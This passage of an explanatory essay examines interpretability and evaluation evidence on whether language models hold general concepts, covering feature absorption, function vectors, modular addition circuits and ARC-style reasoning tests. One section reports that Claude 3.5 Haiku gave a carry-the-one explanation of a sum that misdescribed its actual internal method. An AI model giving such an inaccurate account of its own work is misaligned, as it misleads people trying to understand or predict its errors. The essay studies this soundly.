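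The gap may be only in the autoencoder, since Gemma could spell "short". Besides making a patchy feature look general, absorption can therefore make a general state in the model look patchy. Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, whatever its size or sparsity, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger and sparser ones. A researcher can at least test a feature on a full list of instances, including those likely to have features of their own, and compare its misses with a probe's.

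In *splitting*, unlike absorption, several features together cover what one feature could. One of the autoencoders had a feature for words starting with a lowercase L and another for words starting with a capital L. Together they covered the letter, and it is not obvious that one feature would be a better description than two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, question the assumption that a network has a single correct division into parts. Biologists study cells, organs and whole animals without treating one level as the true one. Williams and colleagues would judge a division by how well it helps us explain, predict and change what the network does. By that standard splitting may be harmless, but absorption is still a fault, because anyone relying on the "starts with S" feature would make the wrong prediction about "short".

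### A cause that changes with the format

A state can control a model's answers and still depend on how someone asks the question. Researchers often give a model a few pairs, such as "hot" with "cold" and "big" with "small", and then a new word to complete. They can find the attention heads that contribute most to the right answer and add up their outputs to get a *function vector*. If they add the vector for opposites to a prompt containing only "fast:", the model may answer "slow", so the vector looks like the model's state for *opposite*.

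Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2025), in *Analogical Reasoning Inside Large Language Models*, extracted function vectors from Llama 3.1 models using open-ended and multiple-choice questions. With open-ended questions, the vectors for opposites were alike in English and French, and differed from those for categories, such as "table" with "furniture". With multiple-choice questions, the vectors for opposites and categories were much like each other and unlike either set of open-ended ones. The vectors that had looked general across languages were therefore not general, because they changed with the question format.

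The researchers then searched for heads whose outputs were similar whenever the relation was the same, regardless of format. The sum of these outputs, which they call a *concept vector*, varied less with format. Its average similarity was 0.8 across languages and 0.7 between open-ended and multiple-choice questions, where 1 means the vectors point in the same direction.

Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026), in *Causality ≠ Invariance*, extended the work to seven relations and four models. The five heads that most affected answers never overlapped with the five that best represented the relation across formats. To compare the vectors' effects, the researchers mixed examples of English opposites with examples of translation into French, and ended with "salty". Without an added vector, Llama 3.1 70B gave the start of the French translation a probability of 49 per cent and "sweet" 2 per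 cent. The table shows which token's probability rose most, in percentage points, when they added each vector for opposites.

| Source of the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended questions in English | "sweet", up 56 | "sweet", up 49 |
| Open-ended questions in French | "su", the start of a French opposite, up 31 | "sweet", up 54 |
| Multiple-choice questions | an opening bracket, up 53 | "sweet", up 35 |

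The function vector from multiple-choice questions evidently captured how such answers begin. The concept vector produced an English opposite each time. But concept vectors generally had less effect than function vectors when the formats matched, and very little when the prompt contained no examples. In the 2025 study, a concept vector could represent the right relation even when the model answered wrongly.

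So the more general state had less control over the answer than the less general one. The "salty" experiment shows that a concept vector can guide an answer when researchers add it, as a general state must be able to do. It doesn't show how much the model normally relies on that vector. Anthropic's experiment with "small" and "opposite" changed the language but always asked for the opposite in the same kind of sentence, so its result may depend on that format.

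For *previous* and *next*, the 2025 study found no steady vector even among the most consistent heads. The models' states for the day before Tuesday did not resemble their states for the word before an asterisk. The study looked only for similar directions, so it could have missed a more complicated representation of these relations. But the same models had trouble extending the relations to new sequences, which makes it less likely that the method missed a general one.

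### Matching a network to any algorithm

Some researchers make the stronger claim that a network carries out a particular algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines the usual test of such claims, using sentences like "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", which should continue with "Juana". A simple algorithm could record whether the giver was named first or second, then answer with the other name. If we change its record from "second" to "first", it will answer "Kristi". If a network works the same way, its answer should also change to "Kristi" when we replace the matching part of its activations with those from a sentence in which the first person named is the giver.

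That part may be distributed over many neurons. Researchers therefore train a reversible mapping that turns a layer's activations into a new list of numbers, with some places reserved for the algorithm's record. They swap the numbers in those places between two sentences, reverse the mapping and run the rest of the network. The mapping is usually linear, like the earlier change from size and tilt to *u* and *v*.

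Sutter and colleagues proved that if the mapping can be any reversible function, then under certain assumptions, for any network that solves the task and any algorithm for it, some mapping makes the two match on every exchange. They assume that there are no more possible inputs than whole numbers, that different inputs always produce different activations, and that for each possible answer, every layer has some activations that would lead to it. The network must also have enough neurons, suitably arranged.

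Under these assumptions, the activations identify the whole sentence. A complicated enough mapping can use them to look up the algorithm's answer after an exchange, then convert that answer into activations that produce it. The mapping therefore carries out the algorithm, and the network only has to pass the sentence in and the answer out.

In their experiments, the mappings worked even on networks that could not solve the task. With a complicated mapping, untrained Pythia models matched the algorithm for the sentences about giving on 100 per cent of exchanges. The largest model tested, with 410 million parameters, began to get such sentences right only after about 3,000 steps of training. Linear mappings matched the algorithm almost perfectly only once that model had finished training, and their success roughly followed the model's success at the task.

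But the complicated mappings failed when Sutter and colleagues trained them on sentences with one set of names and tested them on sentences with another. The theorem shows that a perfect mapping exists, not that anyone can learn it from a limited number of examples and extend it to new ones. Testing a mapping on names, shapes or words left out of its training is therefore a useful control. Using only linear mappings is another, but it would miss anything a network represents in a more complicated way. Linear mappings also sometimes matched the algorithm more often than the network solved the task, so they may have been performing part of the computation.

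Hilary Putnam made a similar claim about physical things in general. In *Representation and Reality* (1988), he argued that every ordinary physical system, even a rock, implements every finite automaton, a simple machine that moves among a fixed number of states. Suppose the machine goes through states A, B, A and B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states. If we let "A" mean the first or third and "B" the second or fourth, the rock has also gone through A, B, A and B.

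David Chalmers, among others, replied that this mapping covers only what the rock actually did, whereas a computer would also have handled different inputs correctly. Exchanging activations tests what a network would have done, and Sutter and colleagues' mappings pass that test, so considering other possible cases is not enough to exclude trivial matches. Chalmers also required separate parts of the computation to correspond to separate parts of the physical system. Sutter and colleagues' mappings violate this requirement because each entry in the new list can depend on every neuron. But the requirement seems too strict for neural networks, which often represent one thing across many neurons.

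Another response resembles Lewis's reply to quus, which was to favour the more natural interpretation. Linear mappings are arguably natural for a neural network, since a neuron can use whatever a weighted sum picks out without further processing. Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear mappings because the success of these mappings tracks the model's own, but say they cannot formally justify the preference.

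### One picture, two ways of drawing it

A network can also produce correct output while its internal representations are disorganised. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar et al., 2025) studies small networks that each draw one picture. Each network takes a pixel's position as input and outputs that pixel's brightness or colour. Running the network at every position produces the whole picture, and any neuron's activity across those positions can be displayed as a picture too.

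Kumar and colleagues compared two networks that drew almost identical images of a skull. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where people picked the images they liked and the site made variations on the networks behind them. The researchers trained the second in the ordinary way to draw the same skull. The Picbreeder network built the skull from orderly, symmetrical parts, and changing a single weight could open its mouth or close one eye. In the second network, the neurons drew irregular patches, and similar changes distorted the picture in ways that made little sense.

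Kumar and colleagues call the second arrangement a *fractured entangled representation*. It is fractured because information that belongs together is split into separate pieces, and entangled because things that ought to vary independently affect one another. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) explains that two representations can be equivalent on everything observed and still respond differently to an intervention. Inspecting the finished skulls would not have revealed which network had a part for the mouth.

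Kumar and colleagues suggest that conventional training tends to produce such representations in large models too, but the skull networks are limited evidence for this. A network that draws only one skull gains nothing from learning that mouths open, while a language model has to handle the same things in millions of different sentences. People had also guided one of the two skull networks through many earlier pictures, so the networks differed in history as well as in training method.

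Evidence from language models is mixed. The function vectors for opposites look fractured, since the model used nearly unrelated directions for the same relation in two formats. But Anthropic's team replaced "small" with "hot" without changing the language or the request for an opposite, which would be hard if the three were badly entangled.

### Controls that a claim should report

Suppose a team reports that a language model has a general state for triangles. The controls it should report depend on its evidence.

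| Evidence | Controls |
|---|---|
| A probe detects triangles | Its score on random labels, and on words and languages absent from its training |
| An autoencoder feature responds to triangles | Results from the same network with random weights; the kinds of triangle that the feature misses; whether it reappears after retraining |
| Changing a state changes answers about triangles | The strength of the change, and its effects in other languages and question formats |
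| A mapping matches the network to an algorithm | The kinds of mapping allowed, the score on an untrained network, and the score on shapes absent from the mapping's training |
| The model answers questions about triangles correctly | Whether an intervention on one property, such as size, leaves the others unchanged |

A failed control removes a piece of evidence that the model has the state, but it does not show that the model lacks it. A researcher who looked only at the "starts with S" feature might have wrongly concluded that Gemma did not represent the first letter of "short".

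## When a network adds, does it use one general rule?

Addition is easier to study than a concept like "triangle" because every pair of numbers has one correct sum, even a pair nobody has added before. Researchers who look for a state that stands for triangles must decide for themselves what it should do in odd cases. If researchers find out how a network adds, they can also work out where its method would fail before they see it make a mistake.

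### Adding on a clock face

The best-understood example is a very small transformer described in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained it to add whole numbers from 0 to 112, with sums starting again from 0 at 113. Hours on a clock work the same way, so three hours after 11 is 2. They trained the network on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers and tested it on the rest.

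The network places the numbers around a circle and adds two numbers by adding their angles. On a clock, each hour takes up 30 degrees, so 11 is at 330 degrees and 3 is at 90. Together they make 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60 degrees, the position of 2.

The network doesn't add the angles directly. It represents each number by the cosine and sine of its angle, which give the position of a point on a circle, and combines them using two rules from school trigonometry:

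cos(*a* + *b*) = cos *a* cos *b* − sin *a* sin *b*

sin(*a* + *b*) = sin *a* cos *b* + cos *a* sin *b*

For 11, the cosine is 0.87 and the sine is −0.5. For 3, they are 0 and 1. The cosine of the sum is 0.87 × 0 − (−0.5) × 1 = 0.5, and its sine is −0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87. Those are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees, so the answer is again 2.

To choose an answer, the network gives each candidate a score, the cosine of the angle between that candidate and the sum. The right answer scores 1, but on our clock its neighbours score 0.87, and on a circle of 113 numbers they would score more than 0.998. The network avoids near-ties by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. Suppose we add a second clock whose hand moves 150 degrees for each hour:

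| Candidate for 11 + 3 | Score at 30° per hour | Score at 150° per hour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.87 | −0.87 | 0 |
| 12 or 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 8 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

The trained network relied on five circles. Its performance fell to chance when Nanda and colleagues removed them, and improved slightly when they removed everything else from its output. Ross would still deny that the network adds, as he does for every machine, but its method is general within its range, because the circles handle a pair of numbers that was missing from training exactly as they handle one that was included.

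### From memorised sums to a general method

At first the network only memorised, soon getting every training pair right but doing badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training pairs, its accuracy on the others rose quickly to nearly 100 per cent. This delayed improvement is called grokking, and researchers also saw it in small networks learning patterns of arbitrary words.

Grokking looks like sudden insight, and Beckmann and Queloz connect it with what they call principled understanding, which replaces a collection of memorised facts with something that unifies them. They cite evidence that networks grow more complex while memorising and then simpler just as they begin to generalise, as we would expect if a rule had replaced the memorised facts.

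Nanda and colleagues found that the change inside the network was much more gradual. The circles began to take over after about 1,400 passes, although accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low for thousands more. The researchers could tell the circles were taking over because removing them increasingly damaged the answers on the *training* pairs. The sudden improvement came later, when the network lost its memorised answers. In between, a test of its behaviour would have missed a general method that was already largely in place.

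Memorising and turning fit the training pairs equally well, so something else must have favoured turning. In this case it was *weight decay*, which keeps shrinking the weights during training and so favours solutions that work with small weights. Without weight decay or something similar, the networks never grokked this task. With enough training pairs, there was no delay, and accuracy on seen and unseen pairs rose together.

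### A different method with the same answers

In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add numbers that return to 0 after 58. Some networks used the clock method. Others also placed the numbers on circles, but then took the point halfway between the two they were adding. On a 12-hour clock, 12 and 2, 11 and 3, and 8 and 6 all add up to 2, and their halfway points all lie on the line through 1 and 7. Each possible answer has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the halfway point. The researchers call this the pizza method because the regions around the lines look like pizza slices.

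The pizza method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their halfway point is the centre whatever their sum. On a clock, the centre is halfway between 4 and 10 and also halfway between 5 and 11, yet the first pair adds up to 2 and the second to 4. No two of the 59 numbers are exactly opposite, but nearly opposite pairs still cause errors. Here too the network compensates by using several circles, because numbers that are opposite on one are not opposite on another. It got 32.8 per cent of the sums right with one circle left and 91.4 per cent with three.

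The network's design affects which method it learns. The clock method multiplies activations, which attention makes easy. A network whose attention the researchers had fixed in place learned the pizza method instead. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) looks for a common algorithm behind the different methods.

The two networks usually give the same answers but take different steps, like the programs that counted a figure's corners or its sides. We don't say that people who use an abacus and people who add in written columns have different concepts of addition. It would be odd to require a network to use one particular method, though we can reasonably ask that its method work on sums it hasn't seen.

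### Rules of thumb in language models

Language models learn to add from ordinary text. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four open models, including two sizes of Llama 3, and found no single procedure. Most of the neurons that mattered responded to a simple pattern in the problem and slightly raised the probability of every answer that fit it.

For "226 − 68 =", one neuron favoured all answers between 150 and 180. Suppose a second neuron favoured answers ending in 8, and a third favoured answers from 140 to 165. Each rule is crude, but only 158 fits all three. The researchers call such a collection of rules a "bag of heuristics", distinct from both a robust algorithm and a store of memorised sums.

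They matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to rules of this kind. On problems to which a rule applied, switching off all its neurons lowered accuracy by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95 per cent. Accuracy on other problems fell less. Many answers stayed correct because several rules had supported them.

On average, more of these neurons applied to the problems that Llama 3 got wrong than to those it got right, but they did less to raise the probability of the right answer. So the models' mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. Some neurons also missed cases. One, for example, responds to most even numbers but not to 226. The "starts with S" feature similarly missed "short", but that gap was in the autoencoder, while these are in the model itself.

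A bag of heuristics can come close to a general rule. If you know the last digit of a sum and can estimate its size with an error of less than 5, you know the sum exactly. A complete and reliable set of such rules would give the right answer for every number in its range. Llama 3's rules are not fully reliable, and the study covered only numbers up to 1,000, which the model reads as single tokens. Nikankin and colleagues caution that a model that reads one digit at a time might add differently.

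### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found more order in some of the same models. They tested three models on all sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5 per cent right, Pythia-6.9B got 77.2 per cent and Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0 per cent.

All three models represent a number by its position on a line and on four circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. A line combined with a circle makes a helix, like the thread of a screw. To add 36 and 59 on the circle of 10, we add 6 and 9 to get 15, one full turn plus 5, so the answer ends in 5. The circle of 100 gives 95 directly, but consecutive numbers on it are only 3.6 degrees apart, so a little noise could turn 95 into 94 or 96. On the circle of 10, consecutive numbers are 36 degrees apart. Kantamneni and Tegmark suggest that models use circles for accuracy,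 as people use decimal digits rather than a slide rule.

They replaced GPT-J's activations for a number with a reconstruction from the helix, and the reconstruction did nearly as much to produce the right sum as the original activations. As a control, they fitted a helix to the numbers in random order, and it had no such effect. They also found that attention heads bring the two numbers together, the next layers build the helix for their sum, and later layers turn it into an answer. However, they could not isolate the step that combines the two numbers, so GPT-J's use of the trigonometric rules remains a hypothesis. The helix also described the activations less well for some other tasks, such as multiplying by 1.5.

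The helix and the bag of heuristics may partly describe the same mechanism. A neuron that takes input from the circle of 10 could respond to every sum that ends in 5, and it would look like a separate heuristic if we examined it alone. But Nikankin and colleagues think that repeating patterns like these are only part of what the models use. *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) still describes a unified account of arithmetic in language models as an open problem.

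### How Claude added 36 and 59

Anthropic's study of "small" and "opposite" in three languages, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path combines something near 36 with something near 60 to get a sum near 92. Another path uses only the last digits and finds that 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. Together, these results give 95, the number nearest 92 that ends in 5.

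When asked how it got the answer, Claude replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The team also traced the answer in that conversation and found the same features as before, so the reply misdescribed what the model had done. Lindsey and colleagues say the model learned to give explanations by imitating those in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

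The reply correctly shows why 95 is right. A person who remembered the sum might give the same reply if they took "How did you get that?" as a request for a reason. By Brandom's standard, being able to give a good reason counts in the model's favour even if that reason did not produce the answer. But the reply would mislead anyone trying to predict the model's mistakes, because forgetting to carry makes an answer too small, while a bad estimate could also make it ten too large.

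The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in texts with no plus sign. One was a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The model could work out the citation's year, 1995, by adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's first volume. When the team replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. The original feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, where the model had to predict when an observation would end.

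This is better evidence of a general state than a correct answer to "36 + 59", because the model must first recognise that the situation calls for addition. It also partly meets Camp's requirement that a thinker be able to use a concept without a matching stimulus. The model can also use a sum as a step in a longer calculation. In "(4 + 5) * 3", its features for 4 + 5 contributed to the answer 27, although on their own they would have led it to write 9. But the team chose these examples from its successes, and says its method gives a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts it has tried.

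### Longer numbers

All of these mechanisms handle short numbers, but addition applies to numbers of any length. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro on random sums of up to 100 digits, with 100 sums at each length. Without tools, every model became much less accurate as the numbers grew, and most already made noticeable errors at 20 digits. Only Gemini 2.5 Pro, when it could write and run code, avoided this decline. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may make fewer errors.

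*Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs* (2026) trained a small model on every two-digit sum. These sums include all 200 cases that can arise in a single column (100 pairs of digits, each with and without a carried 1). The model still failed on three-digit sums, so a lack of basic number facts doesn't explain the failure. One obstacle was layout, since the model could fail even on small numbers written in an unfamiliar way.

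*Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* reports a similar pattern. Its models did well on numbers no longer than those in their training data, but their accuracy often fell sharply on longer ones. Marking which digits belong to the same column helped them add longer numbers, but the paper does not count this as learning the rule of addition. A system can match the right digits and still fail to carry reliably across many columns.

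A long sum could exceed what a model can do in one pass. If so, writing out the steps might help, like the extra memory in Quilty-Dunn's example. The results so far are mixed. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) studied models that put their calculations into words. They got 97.7 to 99.6 per cent of two-digit sums right, but did worse with four and six digits. Accuracy did not fall steadily as carries ran through more columns, so carrying alone does not explain the errors.

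*Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents* (2025) reports more success with a different kind of system. It was trained on worked examples that showed each intermediate step, using numbers of at most five digits. It then made no mistakes on much longer numbers, up to the longest the researchers could test. By contrast, the paper notes that a few trained versions of an older design, the Neural GPU, could handle 2,000-digit numbers, but every version failed on some highly regular examples.

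A network can therefore do well on long random numbers and still have a limit, and *Don't Train It, Write It* (2026) is a clear example. An AI agent wrote an adding mechanism directly into the weights of two small Qwen models. The agent could run the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, but in all ten attempts the resulting model made no errors on 3,000 test sums of up to 30 digits. A model trained in the ordinary way on the same practice material became less accurate as the numbers grew.

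Yet according to the agent's own reports, the mechanism can pass a carry through only a limited number of columns. A carry has to pass through any column whose digits add up to 9, as in 444,444 + 555,556, where a 1 from the last column changes every digit to its left. A run of five to eight such columns could make the mechanism fail, depending on the attempt. Digits in a random column add up to 9 one time in ten, so a run of five starts at any given place about once in 100,000 times. A test of 3,000 random sums would probably contain no such run.

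This mechanism resembles quus because it matches addition on every sum in the test but differs from it elsewhere. The difference can be seen in a description of the mechanism but not in the test scores. This difference counts against the claim that these models have a fully general adding mechanism, but their failures are confined to unusual sums.

### How people add

People also use more than one method. An adult adding 36 and 59 may remember that 6 and 9 make 15, take 1 from 96 because 59 is one less than 60, or write the numbers in columns. Most people would make mistakes adding two 20-digit numbers in their heads. So a mixture of methods or a failure with long numbers doesn't show that a system lacks the concept of addition, unless almost everyone lacks it too.

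A person who has learned to add in columns can use the same steps for 200 columns as for two. They may get tired or lose their place, but they can check their work and recognise a forgotten carry as a mistake. A fair comparison would let a language model write out its steps too, and would test both how often it gets the right answer and whether it can find its own errors.

When Gemini runs code to add two 100-digit numbers, the computer's arithmetic produces the sum, so a correct answer is no evidence that the model itself can carry digits. The model still has to identify the problem as addition and pass on the right numbers. We would say a shopkeeper who uses a calculator has the concept of addition, partly because the shopkeeper knows when to add and would notice if the total for two cheap items came to thousands of pounds.

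## Do models apply abstract concepts to new cases?

Someone who has the concept of addition can use it on a bill that nobody has totalled before. Researchers look for the same flexibility with other concepts by giving a model unfamiliar problems and counting its correct answers. The count measures the model's *performance* on the test. Cognitive scientists distinguish this from *competence*, the general ability that the testers want to know about, and a system can perform well without having that ability or have it and perform badly.

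### What an answer can show

Millière and Buckner describe two ways in which a model can be right for the wrong reasons. It may have memorized the answers because its training text contained the test items or close copies of them. Or it may rely on a surface shortcut, a cue that accompanies the right answer in familiar cases but isn't part of the concept. Suppose every picture in a test of "above" and "below" shows the larger object on top. A model that always says the larger object is above the smaller one will answer every item correctly without using the concept *above*.

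Failure is also hard to interpret, because a model that has worked out the right rule can still miscopy one square of a large grid, and the scorer will mark the whole answer wrong. Researchers can reduce both problems by writing new items and testing the same concept in several ways.

### A puzzle with two solutions

The best-known test of this kind is the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the same rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, so ARC requires both of the abilities that Wu separates. Chollet wanted the rules to depend only on very basic human knowledge, such as what an object is, how to count and how things are arranged in space.

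Language models usually receive the grids as text, with a digit from 0 to 9 for each colour. The digits are arbitrary, so a rule about colours should not depend on which digit is larger.

ConceptARC, a simpler set from 2023, groups its puzzles under 16 concepts, such as *inside and outside* or *same and different*. In one puzzle each grid is a single row, and the answer is the colour in the middle. With invented rows, it might look like this:

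| | Row | Middle colour | Second smallest of the rarest digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| First example | 2 2 7 4 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Second example | 1 3 6 | 3 | 3 |
| A new row | 4 5 9 | 5 | 5 |
| Another new row | 5 8 2 | 8 | 5 |

The last column follows a rule that Claude Sonnet 4 stated when Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, gave it the real puzzle. The rule was to find the digits that occur least often, put them in order and take the second smallest, or the only one if there is just one. It happened to give Claude the right answer on that puzzle. It also fits both examples above and gives the right answer for the first new row, but it fails on the second. Like quus, it matches the intended rule on every case so far, although here anyone can choose a next case where the two rules give different answers.

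### Scores from 2024 to 2026

ARC was hard for AI systems for several years. The best entry in a 2024 competition solved about 54 per cent of a private set of puzzles, short of the 85 per cent needed for the main prize. Chollet and the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the competition, have since released two harder successors. ARC-AGI-2 has the same format as the original, now called ARC-AGI-1. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small interactive games without instructions, so a player must work out both the aim and the rules.

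| Test | Date | System | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | Early version of o3, high effort | 88 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3.0 |
| ARC-AGI-2 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 95.0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best model at release | 0.50 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, standard harness | 62.7 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, harness with OpenAI's context management | 99.9 |

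Chollet and colleagues reported the 3.0 per cent in their 2025 paper on ARC-AGI-2, and OpenAI reported the 95.0 per cent in its own table for GPT-6 Astra. The ARC Prize Foundation reported all the scores for ARC-AGI-3.

A harness is the software that connects a model to a test. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's models. The other harness uses features OpenAI designed to manage the model's context, which is the text available to it. Both scores are for the same model on the same day, so the 37-point gap comes from the harness and not from anything the model learned in between. OpenAI's features may have helped in the same way as the added memory in Quilty-Dunn's example.

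The ARC-AGI series is strong evidence against the view that AI systems cannot work out unfamiliar rules from a few examples. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1 per cent to over 60 per cent in six months. But these scores count only correct answers. On the row 4 5 9, a solver that used "second smallest" would get the same mark as one that used "middle", because both rules give 5.

### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

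Beger and colleagues therefore asked three models (OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4) to state both a rule and an answer for each of the 480 test grids in ConceptARC. They compared the models' rules with rules that people wrote during the original 2023 study. The team sorted the rules by hand into those that captured the intended idea, those that fitted the examples in some other way, and those that did not fit the examples. The table shows how the rules behind *correct* answers divided among these groups when the models received the grids as digits and could run Python code.

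| Solver | Correct answers (%) | Intended rule (%) | Unintended rule that fits (%) | Rule that does not fit (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6 | 72.7 | 20.9 | 6.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4 | 72.4 | 19.7 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0 | 80.3 | 9.5 | 9.1 |
| People | 73 | 91.1 | 3.9 | 5.0 |

The last three figures for people leave out the 19 per cent of their rules that were missing or too unclear to classify. Among the rest, people gave an unintended rule for about 9 per cent of their correct answers, compared with 27 per cent for o3. Someone who looked only at the first column would conclude that o3 was slightly better than people at this kind of abstraction.

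However, a model can abstract and still produce an unintended rule. In another puzzle, the intended rule was to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini's rule was to sort the shapes by size, break ties by the digit for their colour, and remove the first two. That rule is as general as the intended one and uses the concepts of size and order. It shows a different inductive bias, meaning a different preference among the rules that fit. People's rules tended to involve objects and shapes, while the models' rules more often involved cells, rows and numbers.

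Part of this difference may come from the format. People saw coloured squares and the models saw digits, and a person given only the digits might also notice that one was larger than another. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested this. They reply that enthusiasts had taken high scores on the same digits as proof of humanlike abstraction, and the stated rules count against that claim.

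When the models received pictures instead, their scores underestimated, rather than overestimated, how often they had worked out the intended rule. The share of correct answers from o3 dropped to 29.2 per cent, but it stated the intended rule for 40.0 per cent of the grids. Gemini answered 5.8 per cent correctly and stated the intended rule for 23.5 per cent. The models often misjudged the size of the grid, so they could describe what to do and still produce an answer with the wrong number of rows.

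A model's stated rule might not be the one that produced its answer, as with Claude's account of how it added 36 and 59. Beger and colleagues found that the answer matched the stated rule in over 90 per cent of the cases they examined, which rules out careless mismatches. But a match cannot show that the rule produced the answer, since the method Claude described also gives the right sum. Each model also attempted a sample of 48 grids three times, and its three rules fell into the same class in only about 55 per cent of cases. The percentages therefore describe tendencies rather than a fixed method for each puzzle.

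### New alphabets and new symbols

Changing something that should not matter can also expose a shortcut. Researchers have argued over this method since 2023, when Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that GPT-3 matched people on letter-string problems. In a typical problem, *a b c d* changes to *a b c e*, and the solver has to change *i j k l* in the same way. The natural answer is *i j k m*, because the last letter moves one place forward in the alphabet.

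Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell tested whether GPT-3 and its successors had grasped the idea of a next letter or only knew the ordinary alphabet. They rewrote the problems using altered alphabets and showed the solver each new alphabet. For example, if *e* and *m* swap places, the alphabet runs *a b c d m f g h i j k l e n* and so on. If *a b c d* then changes to *a b c m*, *i j k l* should change to *i j k e*. People did about as well as before, but GPT-3 and GPT-4 became much less accurate. We would expect this if the models' earlier success had depended partly on familiar sequences.

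Webb, Holyoak and Lu replied in *Evidence from Counterfactual Tasks Supports Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* that the altered problems also test counting, which language models of that time were bad at. A solver has to keep track of positions in a list to find the letter after *l* in an unfamiliar alphabet. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it solved the altered problems about as well as people.

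The reply is a good one with respect to the analogy. The code could look up a position, but GPT-4 had to recognise that the last letter moves on by one and that it should use the new order. The shopkeeper with the calculator is in much the same situation. Lewis and Mitchell can still point out that people needed no such help, and that finding the next item in a list is a large part of understanding "next". Neither side's results show that GPT-4 lacked the concept altogether, or that it could use it reliably on its own.

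Beger and colleagues tried a similar change on GPT-5.2, a much later model. They replaced the ten digits in ARC grids with punctuation marks and other symbols, leaving the puzzles otherwise the same. On the public ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set, its accuracy dropped from about 79 to about 65 per cent, averaged over two runs, and on ARC-AGI-2 from about 23 to about 15 per cent. They conclude that the model had adapted to the usual digits, probably by training on ARC puzzles. A table of punctuation marks may also be harder for a language model to read, because such tables are rare in its training text. On either explanation, the original score partly reflected familiarity with digits. Still, most of the ability survived the change, so GPT-5.2 was not only exploiting the order of the digits.

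### Correct definitions and failed uses

Teachers often accept a good definition as a sign that a pupil has understood. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that this inference depends on how people misunderstand concepts, and that it may not carry over to machines.

Mancoridis and colleagues treat an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that sorts every possible example into valid and invalid, and write *f*\* for the correct one. People misinterpret a concept in only a limited number of ways. A *keystone* is a set of questions that a person can answer entirely correctly only if their interpretation is *f*\*. Suppose that people either know that a haiku has lines of 5, 7 and 5 syllables or wrongly believe that the pattern is 5, 8, 5. Then asking whether a certain 5-8-5 poem is a haiku would be a keystone. But a model might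 reject that poem and yet accept poems of 5, 7 and 6 syllables, a mistake that no person makes. It would then pass the keystone without having the concept, which Mancoridis and colleagues call *potemkin understanding*, after the legend of Potemkin's sham villages.

To test whether models can use the concepts they can define, researchers chose 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, including slant rhyme, Pareto optimality and the sunk cost fallacy. Seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, defined them correctly 94.2 per cent of the time. The researchers then gave each model tasks that used the concepts it had defined correctly. GPT-4o explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB rhyme scheme, but filled a gap in such a poem with a word that did not rhyme. It then correctly said that the word did not rhyme, so it had the information it needed but failed to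 use it when writing.

Overall, the "potemkin rate" was 0.55 for classifying examples and 0.40 both for producing new ones and for editing them. The models misclassified only a little over a quarter of the examples, but Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate so that random guessing, which is wrong half the time, would score 1. The LessWrong post *Let's look at another "LLMs lack true understanding" paper* undoes the same doubling in a second experiment, where each model graded its own answers to questions it had written. This lowers the rate for Llama 3.3 from 0.82 to 0.41. The average across all the models falls from 0.62 to 0.31, which is still a high rate of self-contradiction.

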